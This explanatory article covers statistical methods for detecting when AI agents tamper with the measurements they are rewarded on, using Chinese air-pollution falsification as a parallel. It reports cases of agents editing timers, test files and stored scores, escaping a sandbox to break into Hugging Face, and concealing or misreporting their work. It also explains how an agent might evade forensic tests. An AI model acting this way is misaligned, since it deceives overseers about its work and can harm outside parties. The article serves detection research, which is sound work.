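# Statistical forensics for detecting when an AI has tampered with the sensors that feed its reward

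## What does it mean for an AI to tamper with the measurements it is rewarded on?

Any artificial intelligence (AI) system that is rewarded for good measurements could cheat by making them show a good outcome that has not occurred. This is called measurement tampering. Statistical forensics is the search for traces of tampering in the readings themselves, or in other data that should agree with them. Economists and environmental scientists developed many of the methods to catch people, such as Chinese city officials who understated air pollution. It is unclear whether the methods would also catch an AI system, because they rest on assumptions about how the suspect behaves.

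### Reward, measurement and ground truth

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, the objective is a number called the reward. The agent tries things, and training makes whatever earned more reward more likely next time. The designer picks a reward that should rise when the agent does the intended task. Usually the outcome of the task can't be fed straight into the reward, so something has to measure it first. For example, a company training an AI to write software wants code that always works, but it can easily check only whether the code passes unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The test results are the measurements, and whether the code really works is the ground truth, meaning what actually happened rather than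 what was measured.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the problem a mathematical form. In a simplified version, let *s* stand for the part of the world that the task concerns, *M* for the process that measures it, and *R* for the reward function, the rule that turns a measurement into a reward. The agent then receives

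reward = *R*(*M*(*s*))

and it can push the result up by acting on any of the three letters. In the authors' running example, an agent moves around a grid and earns a point for each diamond in a goal area. Pushing diamonds into the area changes *s*, which is the intended job. The agent could also stick little pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, so that the goal area looks full wherever the real diamonds are. That changes *M*, and it is measurement tampering. Or the agent could get at the program that computes the points and rewrite the rule, which changes *R*. Everitt and colleagues call this last move reward function tampering and treat it as a separate problem with separate remedies.

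It matters that *s* covers only what the task concerns, in this case the diamonds. A camera still works correctly when a picture is held up to its lens, because it shows whatever is in front of it. But the picture breaks the link between the diamonds and the image, which is what *M* describes.

An agent can also earn a high score without tampering, by changing what is measured in a way the designer did not intend. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013), a study of pollution data from Chinese cities, counts falsifying or hiding data as manipulation, but not temporary driving bans or factory closures. Those measures may be wasteful, and a city may adopt them only to meet its targets, but the air does get cleaner for a while and the readings are accurate. In the notation above, the city has changed *s* in an unwelcome way without changing *M*. Researchers call both this and measurement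 tampering "reward hacking", which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

Tampering with a test is not always easy to distinguish from gaming it. A program that stores the expected answers to known unit tests does not work, yet the tests run as written and their results are accurate for the inputs they cover. Most people would call this gaming rather than tampering, though the overseer is equally misled. Intent does not help distinguish the two, because an overseer can rarely observe it. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, classify suspicious edits only by comparing the software before and after, without considering the AI model's intent.

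### The surroundings, the instrument and the record

A reading can go wrong around the sensor, inside the instrument, or in the record that somebody keeps of what the instrument showed.

Tampering with a sensor's surroundings leaves the sensor working as built but makes what it measures unrepresentative. French authorities suspect this happened at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose weather station supplies the daily temperature for Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that users of the betting platform Polymarket won money on unexpected temperature spikes there twice in April 2026. The national weather service, Météo-France, examined the sensor data, inspected the station and then filed a complaint, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket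 Bets* (2026). Early reports suggested a hair dryer, a lighter or coincidence as explanations. If someone did warm the sensor, the thermometer correctly measured air that was not typical of Paris.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the software version. Its test cases include short programs that represent a vault with a diamond in it. Three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one case the code removes the diamond and leaves a rock of equal hardness, so the hardness check runs properly and returns the value a diamond would give.

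The same program corrupts the other two checks by altering the instruments themselves. It replaces the function that measures shine with one that always returns 5, the diamond's value, and it rewrites the function that describes the vault so that the list always includes a diamond. All three measurements now look right, but the vault holds no diamond. Everitt and colleagues imagine a similar case with a physical instrument, in which a self-driving car discovers a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver. The bug lets the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. For AI agents, "instrument" has to be defined broadly. It includes a clock if the reward depends on speed, and a file of unit tests if the reward depends on passing them. An agent that edits the test file to force a pass has done much the same thing as the car.

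An AI can tamper with the record of a measurement after the instrument has measured correctly. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that is allowed to revise its own harness, the software that runs the agent, scores it and stores the results. Among many harmless edits, the agent adds two lines that replace the accuracy the harness has just computed with 1.0, a perfect score, before the result is saved.

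A record can also mislead by leaving things out. Deleting a failing test raises the pass rate even though every remaining result is true. Ghanem and Zhang describe how a city could similarly discard its most polluted hours by claiming the equipment was faulty, since the rules required only 12 valid hours of monitoring a day for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). A city can also drop whole stations. In *Beijing's hazardous blue sky*, Andrews found that Beijing shut its two most polluted stations in 2006 and in 2008 began monitoring beyond the sixth ring road, 15 to 20 kilometres from the centre. By his analysis, about 71 of the 286 officially clean days Beijing announced for 2010 would not have counted as clean if the stations had stayed where they were. An official of the city's environmental bureau denied that it had stopped using data from the two stations. Dialogue Earth's *Battle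 of the blue skies* reports that Andrews responded with official documents that, by his account, show the bureau used seven stations from 1998 to the end of 2005.

### Blue-sky days

Chinese pollution monitoring is a close counterpart because of the incentive cities faced. Each city had to publish a daily air pollution index that ran up to 500. To calculate it, the city converted the average concentrations of three pollutants to a common scale and took the highest value. A day with an index of 100 or less met the national standard, and many cities called it a "blue-sky day". Andrews's *Seeing Through the Smog* explains that the yearly count of these days became the most closely watched sign of a city's progress, and that by 2006 the government was ranking cities on it.

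Ghanem and Zhang set out how the count turned into a grade between 2006 and 2010. A city with automated monitors received 20 points if more than 85 percent of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30 percent were. In between, with *p* as the share of blue-sky days, it received

20 × (*p* − 0.30) / 0.55

points. One extra day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. The size of the improvement on that day made no difference: an index of 100 earned as much as an index of 20, and an index of 101 earned nothing. The limit of 100 is a reward threshold, the reading at which the reward jumps. Across the 113 cities that had to report, blue-sky days made up 84.6 percent of the total from 2001 to 2010, almost exactly the share that earned full marks.

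The officials facing this incentive also supplied the figures. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a textbook principal-agent problem, in which a principal, here the central government, delegates work to an agent whose conduct it cannot see. Before the government automated the network, local bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without validation, and the officials' promotion depended partly on meeting targets. Regulators told the researchers that the usual methods were selective reporting and misreporting; tricks that made the news, such as spraying water in front of a monitor, were probably rarer.

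In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent that sees the world through the same camera as its reward function has some reason to keep the lens clean, because it needs the view to act. It loses this reason when it has a separate source of information. City officials had such a source, since they could read the true figure and report a different one.

### Where the comparison may fail

Ghanem and Zhang model a day's pollution as a part that the city controls plus a random part that it does not. The random part is why untampered readings should spread smoothly across the limit. An AI agent may face much less randomness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 report, provides some evidence of this. It describes an experiment in which prompts told language models what accuracy to aim for, from 0 to 100 percent, and a model with a low target gave wrong answers to simple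 questions. This doesn't prove that models can control their scores precisely, but an agent that could do so could also keep its score well away from a suspicious threshold.

Cities had to report every day, and Ghanem and Zhang doubt that officials could have hidden their manipulation, because they would have needed to know in advance how the whole period's readings would be distributed. But a software agent might produce thousands of readings in an hour, look at them together and smooth out anything odd before submitting them.

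An AI may know about the forensic tests, because the methods are published and language models learn from published text. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), which looks for deliberate underperformance in the pattern of a model's answers, concedes that a sophisticated enough model could imitate the honest pattern. However, a model that can hide its tampering may not do so. Current agents often cheat when they get the chance, and Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CheatBench* that the rate of cheating was no lower in runs where an agent voiced suspicion that the task was a test of its honesty.

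### What a statistical test measures

A distribution describes how often each value occurs. Its density at a value is the number of readings per unit near that value. If 20 days in a year have an index from 101 through 105, the density in that range is 4 days per index point.

Forensic tests start by assuming no tampering and work out what the readings should then look like. In *Seeing Through the Smog*, Andrews reasons that a city that reports its air pollution index honestly should land just below the limit (96 to 100) about as often as just above it (101 to 105). In 2000, Xi'an had 21 days in the lower band and 20 in the upper. In 2007, it had 48 days in the lower band and none in the upper.

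Suppose that each of those 48 days had an even chance of falling on either side, like the toss of a coin. On average 24 would fall below. The standard error, a measure of how far the count typically strays from that average by luck, is the square root of 48 × ½ × ½, or about 3.5 days. Xi'an's count was 24 days above the average, nearly seven standard errors. The chance of 48 heads in 48 tosses is about one in 280 trillion. (Smog can linger for days, so real days are less independent than coin tosses and the true standard error is probably larger, though hardly by enough to rescue Xi'an.)

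Most cases are less blatant, and an investigator needs a rule for when to raise a flag. One rule is to flag any city with 31 or more of its 48 days below the limit. An honest city would be flagged by chance 3 percent of the time. This is the rule's false positive rate, the share of honest cases that it flags. If officials took half of the days that truly fell just above the limit and reported them as just below, the rule would catch them 96 percent of the time. This is its power, the probability of flagging tampering of a given size. If they moved only a quarter of those days, the power would drop to 45 percent, so passing the test would be weak evidence of honesty. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest cities but miss more dishonest ones.

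All of these figures depend on comparing the readings to tosses of a fair coin. A departure from an even split is evidence of tampering only if honest readings would have split evenly. That assumption is reasonable for PM10, because each index point covers 2 micrograms per cubic metre on both sides of 100. For sulphur dioxide, under the official conversion table that Andrews reproduces, a point covers 2 micrograms below the limit and 6.5 above it. An honest city whose worst pollutant was sulphur dioxide could therefore record about three times as many days just above 100 as just below. If its officials moved a third of the days just above 100 to just below it, the split would look even.

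A forensic test depends on an accurate model of honest readings. Scientists have standard curves for how air pollution varies from day to day, but there is no equally well-established curve for an honest AI agent's running times or test scores. An agent that works until it passes a threshold and then stops would produce a cluster of readings on the rewarded side without tampering.

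## Have AI agents been caught doing it?

Researchers have caught AI agents tampering with software timers, test files and stored scores, but none of these cases involved a physical sensor such as an air-quality monitor. Researchers usually caught the agents by reading their code or transcripts, or by setting traps, rather than by analysing the readings statistically. Most published rates count every kind of cheating, including looking up the answers, so they overstate how often agents tamper with measurements.

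### Early cases

In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks with increasing opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent, and tried to hide it in seven of those. Wang and colleagues cite the experiment when discussing changes to reward code and to the tests that guard it. Everitt and colleagues call changing the reward code "reward function tampering". Altering a guard test is closer to measurement tampering, because the test exists to report whether the code is intact. Denison and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the models, so the 0.14 percent rate is weak evidence of how often tampering happened in ordinary use.

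In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that a model had altered the timer that scored its speed. A running time is the difference between two clock readings, so an agent that controls the clock can make a program look arbitrarily fast without speeding it up. METR found a lot of cheating in the same set of research-engineering tasks. One task was to speed up a script that trains a language model while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. METR reported cheating in nearly 100 percent of runs on that task, according to the blog post *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

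Palisade Research, another evaluator, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board, so the file no longer showed the position the players had reached. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs.

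*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems and let them easily edit the test files or store the expected answers. An edited test file is about the easiest form of tampering to detect, because a program can compare the file before and after. *EvilGenie* also used a language model to judge the agents' work. This was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and extra tests hidden from the agents added little. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, agents could skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. The 13 models cheated at rates from 0 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9 percent (a DeepSeek model).

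### Traps that catch cheating automatically

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, and a language model that reads them can make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by planting opportunities to cheat. Agents play text games such as Wordle and Battleship and can also browse a mock file system. In some games the file system contains the answer, or source code with a bug the agent can exploit. In two-player games it may contain the opponent's instructions, or a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. Every action passes through a program that has the location of each trap, so the program can flag the agent with certainty as soon as the agent triggers one.

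Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, giving each five runs of three games in every environment. On average, the models triggered a trap in 17.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5 percent. The rate varied even more by type of trap. Models exploited the bugs in 34.8 percent of runs but wrote to the opponent's file in only 3.8 percent. In smaller experiments with five of the models, most cheated more as the games got harder. All five cheated less when the prompt forbade it, but no such instruction eliminated cheating.

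The certainty extends only to the cheats that the designers thought of, and the program would count an agent that cheated in some other way as honest. None of the four traps involves altering a reading, so the 17.2 percent is a rate of reward hacking, not of measurement tampering. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since extended the method to real-world terminal and coding tasks, which are closer to the work that companies give to agents.

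### How far cheating inflates scores

In cybersecurity evaluations, the measured pass rate can be far higher than the true one. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. The models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly.

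Earlier audits found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The NIST figure isn't directly comparable because it includes failed runs, but that can't explain most of the hundredfold gap between it and the newer results. Either newer models cheat far more or the earlier auditors missed most of the cheating.

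Stern warnings reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent in Kouremetis's study, but agents also shifted from web searches to probing the evaluation's infrastructure. A warning may therefore deter obvious cheating and leave investigators with cheating that is harder to find. Asking the model whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

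Agents that work together can also learn cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

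This matters for statistics as well as safety, because many tests treat each reading as separate evidence, like the coin tosses used to judge Xi'an's pollution figures. If one agent's cheat can spread through a team, a hundred suspicious results may all come from that one agent.

### Agents that rewrite their own tests

Some agents improve themselves by repeatedly editing the harness that runs and scores them and keeping the versions that do best. Wang and colleagues looked for tampering in the published runs of four such systems and of ScientistOne, a research system whose agents can modify their workspace and shared settings.

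Nobody had established which of the real edits were tampering, so the researchers first tested auditors on planted examples. They had a language model insert pairs of edits into recorded changes. One edit in each pair broke a rule, such as the rule that a saved score must match the computed one, and the other appeared to serve the same purpose without breaking it. The auditor they chose, an inexpensive model called GPT 5.6 Luna, found 74.9 percent of the planted tampering when it had to search for it, and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the legitimate edits. They then ran it on the real runs, where each iteration is one round of self-modification.

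| System | Iterations with at least one flag | Average flags inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| ADAS | 84.6% | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

The middle column shows how often the auditor flagged an iteration, not how often tampering occurred. The auditor's false positive rate of 6.3 percent applies to a single edit, and an iteration can contain many. If an iteration had ten honest edits and the auditor judged each one independently, it would flag at least one of them 48 percent of the time. With three honest edits, the figure would be 18 percent, about the same as AFlow's entire rate. Ordinary edits may set off fewer false alarms, though, because the planted honest edits closely resembled tampering. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the tampering it was meant to find,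 which lowers the flagged share. The high rates for ADAS and HyperAgents probably reflect a good deal of real tampering, but the amount is uncertain.

Some flags don't concern measurements, because the auditor also looked for other breaches, such as an agent using resources without permission. In HyperAgents, 59 percent of the flags concerned how the system evaluated results, and in DGM, 30 percent concerned how it recorded them. In both systems, flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. This is to be expected if some of those edits inflated scores, because both systems use scores to decide which versions to keep.

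### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The flag is the measurement, and the ground truth is whether the agent exploited the flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access found a way online and set up a shared message board. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions.

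ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours agents developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark. Most of them soon had the right flag. But some had read the benchmark's public description, which mentions a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they kept attacking other systems for days to get past it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra work didn't raise their scores.

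The flags were therefore correct, but the agents hadn't earned them, so the basic cheat was more like stealing an exam answer than tampering with a sensor. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that some agents had also made records of their commands misleading. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) judge in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that the evidence of the main violation survived. They also explain why an agent in this position had little reason to stop. Giving up on an impossible task earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected, disqualification, could take away only the credit for that task.

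OpenAI traced the attack to its agents through a security alert, not through their scores. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July a security monitor at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials, and a day later investigators connected it to the attack. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access earlier, in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how extensively the agents were communicating. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations.

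### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 6 December 2026, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The AI safety company Gray Swan had published scores showing this a few days earlier. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the percentage of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

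The margins of error are wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but not nearly wide enough to explain the gap between the best and worst models. It is less clear what the scores show about measurement tampering because, by Faisal's account, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which was bad behaviour but did not falsify any measurement.

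A score of this kind counts only the cheating that graders recognise. If an agent hides its tampering from them, the run counts as honest and the model looks better. Gray Swan's headline scores come with no estimate of how often this happens, so they cannot show whether the newest models have stopped tampering or become better at hiding it.

Some evidence supports this concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short study by the blogger peralice (2026), found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs on one task. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Phan and colleagues had found no drop in cheating when agents voiced suspicion of a test, so this may be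 a new ability, though peralice calls the results very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also seemed almost perfectly honest on most of the other tasks in peralice's own benchmark. When the automatic grader flagged it for cheating, peralice at first assumed the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded reasonable. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported its solutions, describing different numbers from the ones it had used.

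## Does a pile-up of readings just past the reward threshold show tampering?

A pile-up of readings just past the reward threshold is good evidence of tampering only if the suspect could not have produced it honestly. Officials in Chinese cities mostly could not, because the weather changed each day's pollution too much for them to hit a target exactly. But an AI agent can often produce a pile-up honestly by stopping work once it passes the threshold.

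### How the discontinuity test works

In 2007 Xi'an reported 48 days just below the pollution limit and none just above it. Comparing that split with coin tosses, which assumes a day is equally likely to fall on either side, was enough to make it look suspicious. But that assumption is poor when the density of readings slopes. Most cities had many more moderately polluted days than badly polluted ones, so the density was already falling at the limit, and a city that reported honestly would have had somewhat more days just below it than just above. A discontinuity test allows for this slope and looks for a sudden jump at the limit.

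McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, set out the standard version for a different purpose. Economists often estimate the effect of something like a scholarship by comparing students who barely qualified with students who barely missed out. The comparison misleads if students can push themselves over the line, and a surplus of students just past it suggests that they do. The test has four steps:

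1. Sort the readings into narrow bins, with the edge of a bin exactly at the threshold so that no bin mixes the two sides. The height of a bin is the share of all readings that fall in it, divided by its width.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line to the heights of the bins within a distance *h* of the threshold. This distance is the bandwidth. Nearby bins count most, and the weight shrinks steadily to zero at distance *h*. Statisticians call this local linear regression.
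3. Find the height at which each line meets the threshold. These two heights estimate the density just above it, *f*(above), and just below it, *f*(below). The jump is θ = ln *f*(above) − ln *f*(below).
4. Divide θ by its standard error to get a number called *t*. With *n* readings in total, the standard error is the square root of

(24/5) × (1/*f*(above) + 1/*f*(below)) / (*nh*)

When readings below the threshold earn the reward, as with pollution, tampering should make θ negative. The usual rule flags a city if *t* is below −1.645, which happens by chance in about 5 percent of cities that haven't tampered.

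The factor of 24/5 comes from allowing for a slope in the density. Just counting the readings within the bandwidth on each side would replace the 24/5 with 1, but it would also flag honest cities whose density was falling.

Suppose a city's PM10 readings, in milligrams per cubic metre, have a density of 6 just below the limit of 0.150 and 4 just above it. Density is the share of readings per milligram, so at a density of 6, a band one microgram wide contains 0.6 percent of the days. The jump θ is ln(4/6), or −0.41. With a bandwidth of 0.02 and ten years of daily readings, *n* is 3,650 and the variance is 4.8 × (1/4 + 1/6) / 73, or 0.027. The standard error is 0.17 and *t* is about −2.4, so the test flags the city.

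With only one year of readings and the same jump of −0.41, the standard error rises to 0.52 and *t* is about −0.8, so the test raises no flag. If the true jump is −0.41, the power of the test is about 79 percent with ten years of readings and 19 percent with one, so a pass on one year's data is only weak evidence against tampering.

McCrary found that the width of the bins hardly matters as long as the bandwidth is more than ten times as large, but the bandwidth itself matters a lot. If it is too wide, a straight line can't follow the curve of the density, and a bend may look like a jump. If it is too narrow, few readings remain. McCrary recommends choosing the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide. This gives an investigator some freedom to find the desired answer, so checking results at several bandwidths is worthwhile. In McCrary's simulations, with as few as 1,000 readings,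 the test wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of honest samples, close to the intended 5. But the simulated readings were independent of one another, unlike smog readings from successive days.

Statisticians have since developed alternatives. The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a simple comparison of counts near the threshold, much like the coin tosses, as a useful check on the main test. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) presents a newer density estimator, by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, that needs no bins. All of these methods test for the same jump, so they share most of the strengths and weaknesses described below.

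### What the test found in Chinese cities

*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined the daily index in 37 large cities from June 2000 to October 2009. The index was 99 on 1,367 days, 100 on 1,005 days and 101 on 509 days. The estimate of θ was −0.78, with a standard error of 0.03, so the density just above the limit was less than half the density just below it.

They also checked whether the jump was larger where the incentive was stronger. From 2003, at least 80 percent of a city's days in a year had to be blue-sky days for it to qualify for a national award as an environmental "model city". The table gives θ for the index, and for PM10 on days when PM10 was the worst pollutant. "Model cities" covers each winner's readings from the year before its award onwards.

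| Sample | θ for the index | θ for PM10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All cities and years | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| 2000–2002 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| 2003–2006 | −0.96 | −0.69 |
| 2007–2009 | −0.89 | −0.66 |
| Model cities | −1.57 | −0.85 |
| Other cities | −0.54 | −0.54 |

The jump did grow after 2003, and it was larger in model cities. Both differences are much smaller for PM10 than for the index, so the index figures probably exaggerate the effect of the award. The jump in winning cities was also as large after they had won as before, which the award can't explain.

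Chen and colleagues then measured the pressure on each city more directly, by calculating what share of the days remaining as of the end of September had to be blue-sky days for the city to reach the target. In the year of an award, a winning city that needed 60 percent was 6.2 percentage points more likely than one that needed 10 percent to report a PM10 reading just below the limit on a given day, and 3.0 points less likely to report one just above it. These effects are large, because readings just below the limit made up only 5.9 percent of the data and readings just above it only 2.3 percent. After the award, pressure had no clear effect.

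This result rules out many innocent explanations, since neither the weather nor the design of the index depends on how far a city is from its target. But a city under pressure may also close more factories, so the result doesn't separate false readings from real improvements. The sharpness of the jump is better evidence for telling them apart.

Ghanem and Zhang had confidential data on the concentration of each pollutant, which let them test 111 cities individually. Their 2013 working paper reports suspicious PM10 readings in 61 cities, or 55 percent. Its tables show 52 cities, or 47 percent, with a *t*-statistic below −1.645 at the main bandwidth, and most of the other nine fall below it only at a narrower or wider bandwidth. The published 2014 version reports about 50 percent. Chance alone would have flagged five or six cities. Beijing's *t*-statistic was −8.7, while Shanghai showed no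 suspicious jump.

Officials falsifying readings to gain blue-sky days would have had much less reason to falsify sulphur dioxide, which was the worst pollutant on about 9 percent of days, or nitrogen dioxide, which was the worst on 0.2 percent. At the main bandwidth, the test flagged 19 cities for sulphur dioxide and five for nitrogen dioxide. The difference from PM10 fits the incentive, although 19 is still more than chance would explain. The nitrogen dioxide figure is unreliable because very few days came near the limit. As a placebo test, Ghanem and Zhang moved the threshold to PM10 concentrations of 0.100 and 0.200, where the reward does not change, and found hardly any jumps.

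Their tables also show 11 cities where PM10 readings had a significant jump in the wrong direction, with more days just over the limit than just under it. No official would fake such a jump, and although chance would account for five or six of these cities, it would not account for Zibo, where *t* was 5.9. Something other than tampering must therefore sometimes produce jumps in these data. Even so, a false positive rate twice as high as intended would yield only about 11 of the 52 flagged cities.

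### Estimating how many days were false

A large *t* is strong evidence of a jump, but it doesn't measure how much tampering occurred. The size of the jump isn't a reliable guide either. In the city with densities of 4 above the limit and 6 below, the honest density may have been 5 on both sides, with officials moving a fifth of the days just above the limit to just below it. One in six of the days just below would then be false. If the honest density was instead 4 on both sides and officials brought in days from further up the scale, one in three would be false. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) notes that researchers have used the size of a jump to estimate the share of manipulated cases near a threshold, but for pollution the estimate depends on where the false days came from.

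*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) avoids this problem by using readings that officials had no reason to change to estimate what the whole distribution would have been without manipulation. An earlier version, *Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018), assumes that officials falsify a day's reading only if the true PM10 concentration is over the limit, and that they then always report it as under. It also assumes that they leave everything outside a window from 0.135 to 0.180 alone, because residents would notice a bigger lie.

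If officials only changed readings from one value inside the window to another, the number of days in the window is still correct, even though the individual readings may not be. The method therefore uses the exact readings outside the window but only the number of days inside it. Statisticians call a reading "censored" when they know only the range it falls in.

The next step is to find the smooth curve that makes these data most probable. The candidates come from a flexible family that includes the lognormal and Weibull curves, which are both commonly used to describe air pollution. Let *g* be the density of a candidate curve and *G*(*x*) the share of days it puts at or below *x*. Each day outside the window contributes the value of *g* at its reading, and each day inside contributes *G*(0.180) − *G*(0.135). The fitted curve is the one that makes the product of all the contributions as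 large as possible.

The best curve then gives the share of days that should honestly have met the limit, *G*(0.150). If *F* is the share that the city reported, the false share of its blue-sky days is

(*F* − *G*(0.150)) / *F*

A city that reported blue-sky days 80 percent of the time when the curve implies 76 percent would have falsified 5 percent of its reported blue-sky days, or about 15 days a year.

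In Beijing, an estimated 4 to 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days reported each year were false, for a total of 208 from 2001 to 2010, or about 21 a year. The other cities averaged 94 false days over the decade, and the highest total was 396. Under the grading formula of 2006 to 2010, 21 extra blue-sky days a year would have been worth about 2 of the 20 points for air quality.

These estimates could be too low, because the method misses readings that officials lowered from above 0.180 and any effect of placing monitors in cleaner spots. They could also be too high. If a city shut factories on days that were heading just over the limit, true readings would fall below it, and the method would count them as false. Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with taxes. Danish taxpayers bunch at incomes where the tax rate changes, even though third parties report those incomes, which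 leaves little room to falsify them.

### Jumps and bunching without tampering

The way an index converts measurements into points can by itself create a jump in the number of readings. The density of index scores equals the density of the concentration multiplied by the number of micrograms each point covers. For PM10, a point covers one microgram below an index of 50 and two above, so the density of untampered scores doubles there. Chen and colleagues counted 1,408 days at 50 and 2,034 at 51, and simulations confirmed that the index's definition could produce such a jump.

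The same effect can hide tampering in the sulphur dioxide index, because each index point covers more micrograms above 100 than below it. Ghanem and Zhang flagged 19 cities when they tested sulphur dioxide concentrations but only four when they tested its index. An investigator should therefore test the rawest measurement available.

Rounding also causes jumps. Chen and colleagues found that when weather observers in China judged visibility by eye, their reports clustered at multiples of five kilometres, even though nobody rewarded them for it. Software also rounds, and thresholds tend to be round numbers, such as 90 percent accuracy or a running time of ten seconds, so a cluster caused by rounding can easily fall where an investigator is looking for tampering.

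Real pollution cuts should make readings bunch below the limit without a jump in their density at the limit. Suppose a city closes factories whenever it expects a dirty day, and always aims for 140 micrograms against a limit of 150. Because of the wind, the actual reading may still be 125 or 160. This random variation keeps the density smooth even if the city's target never changes.

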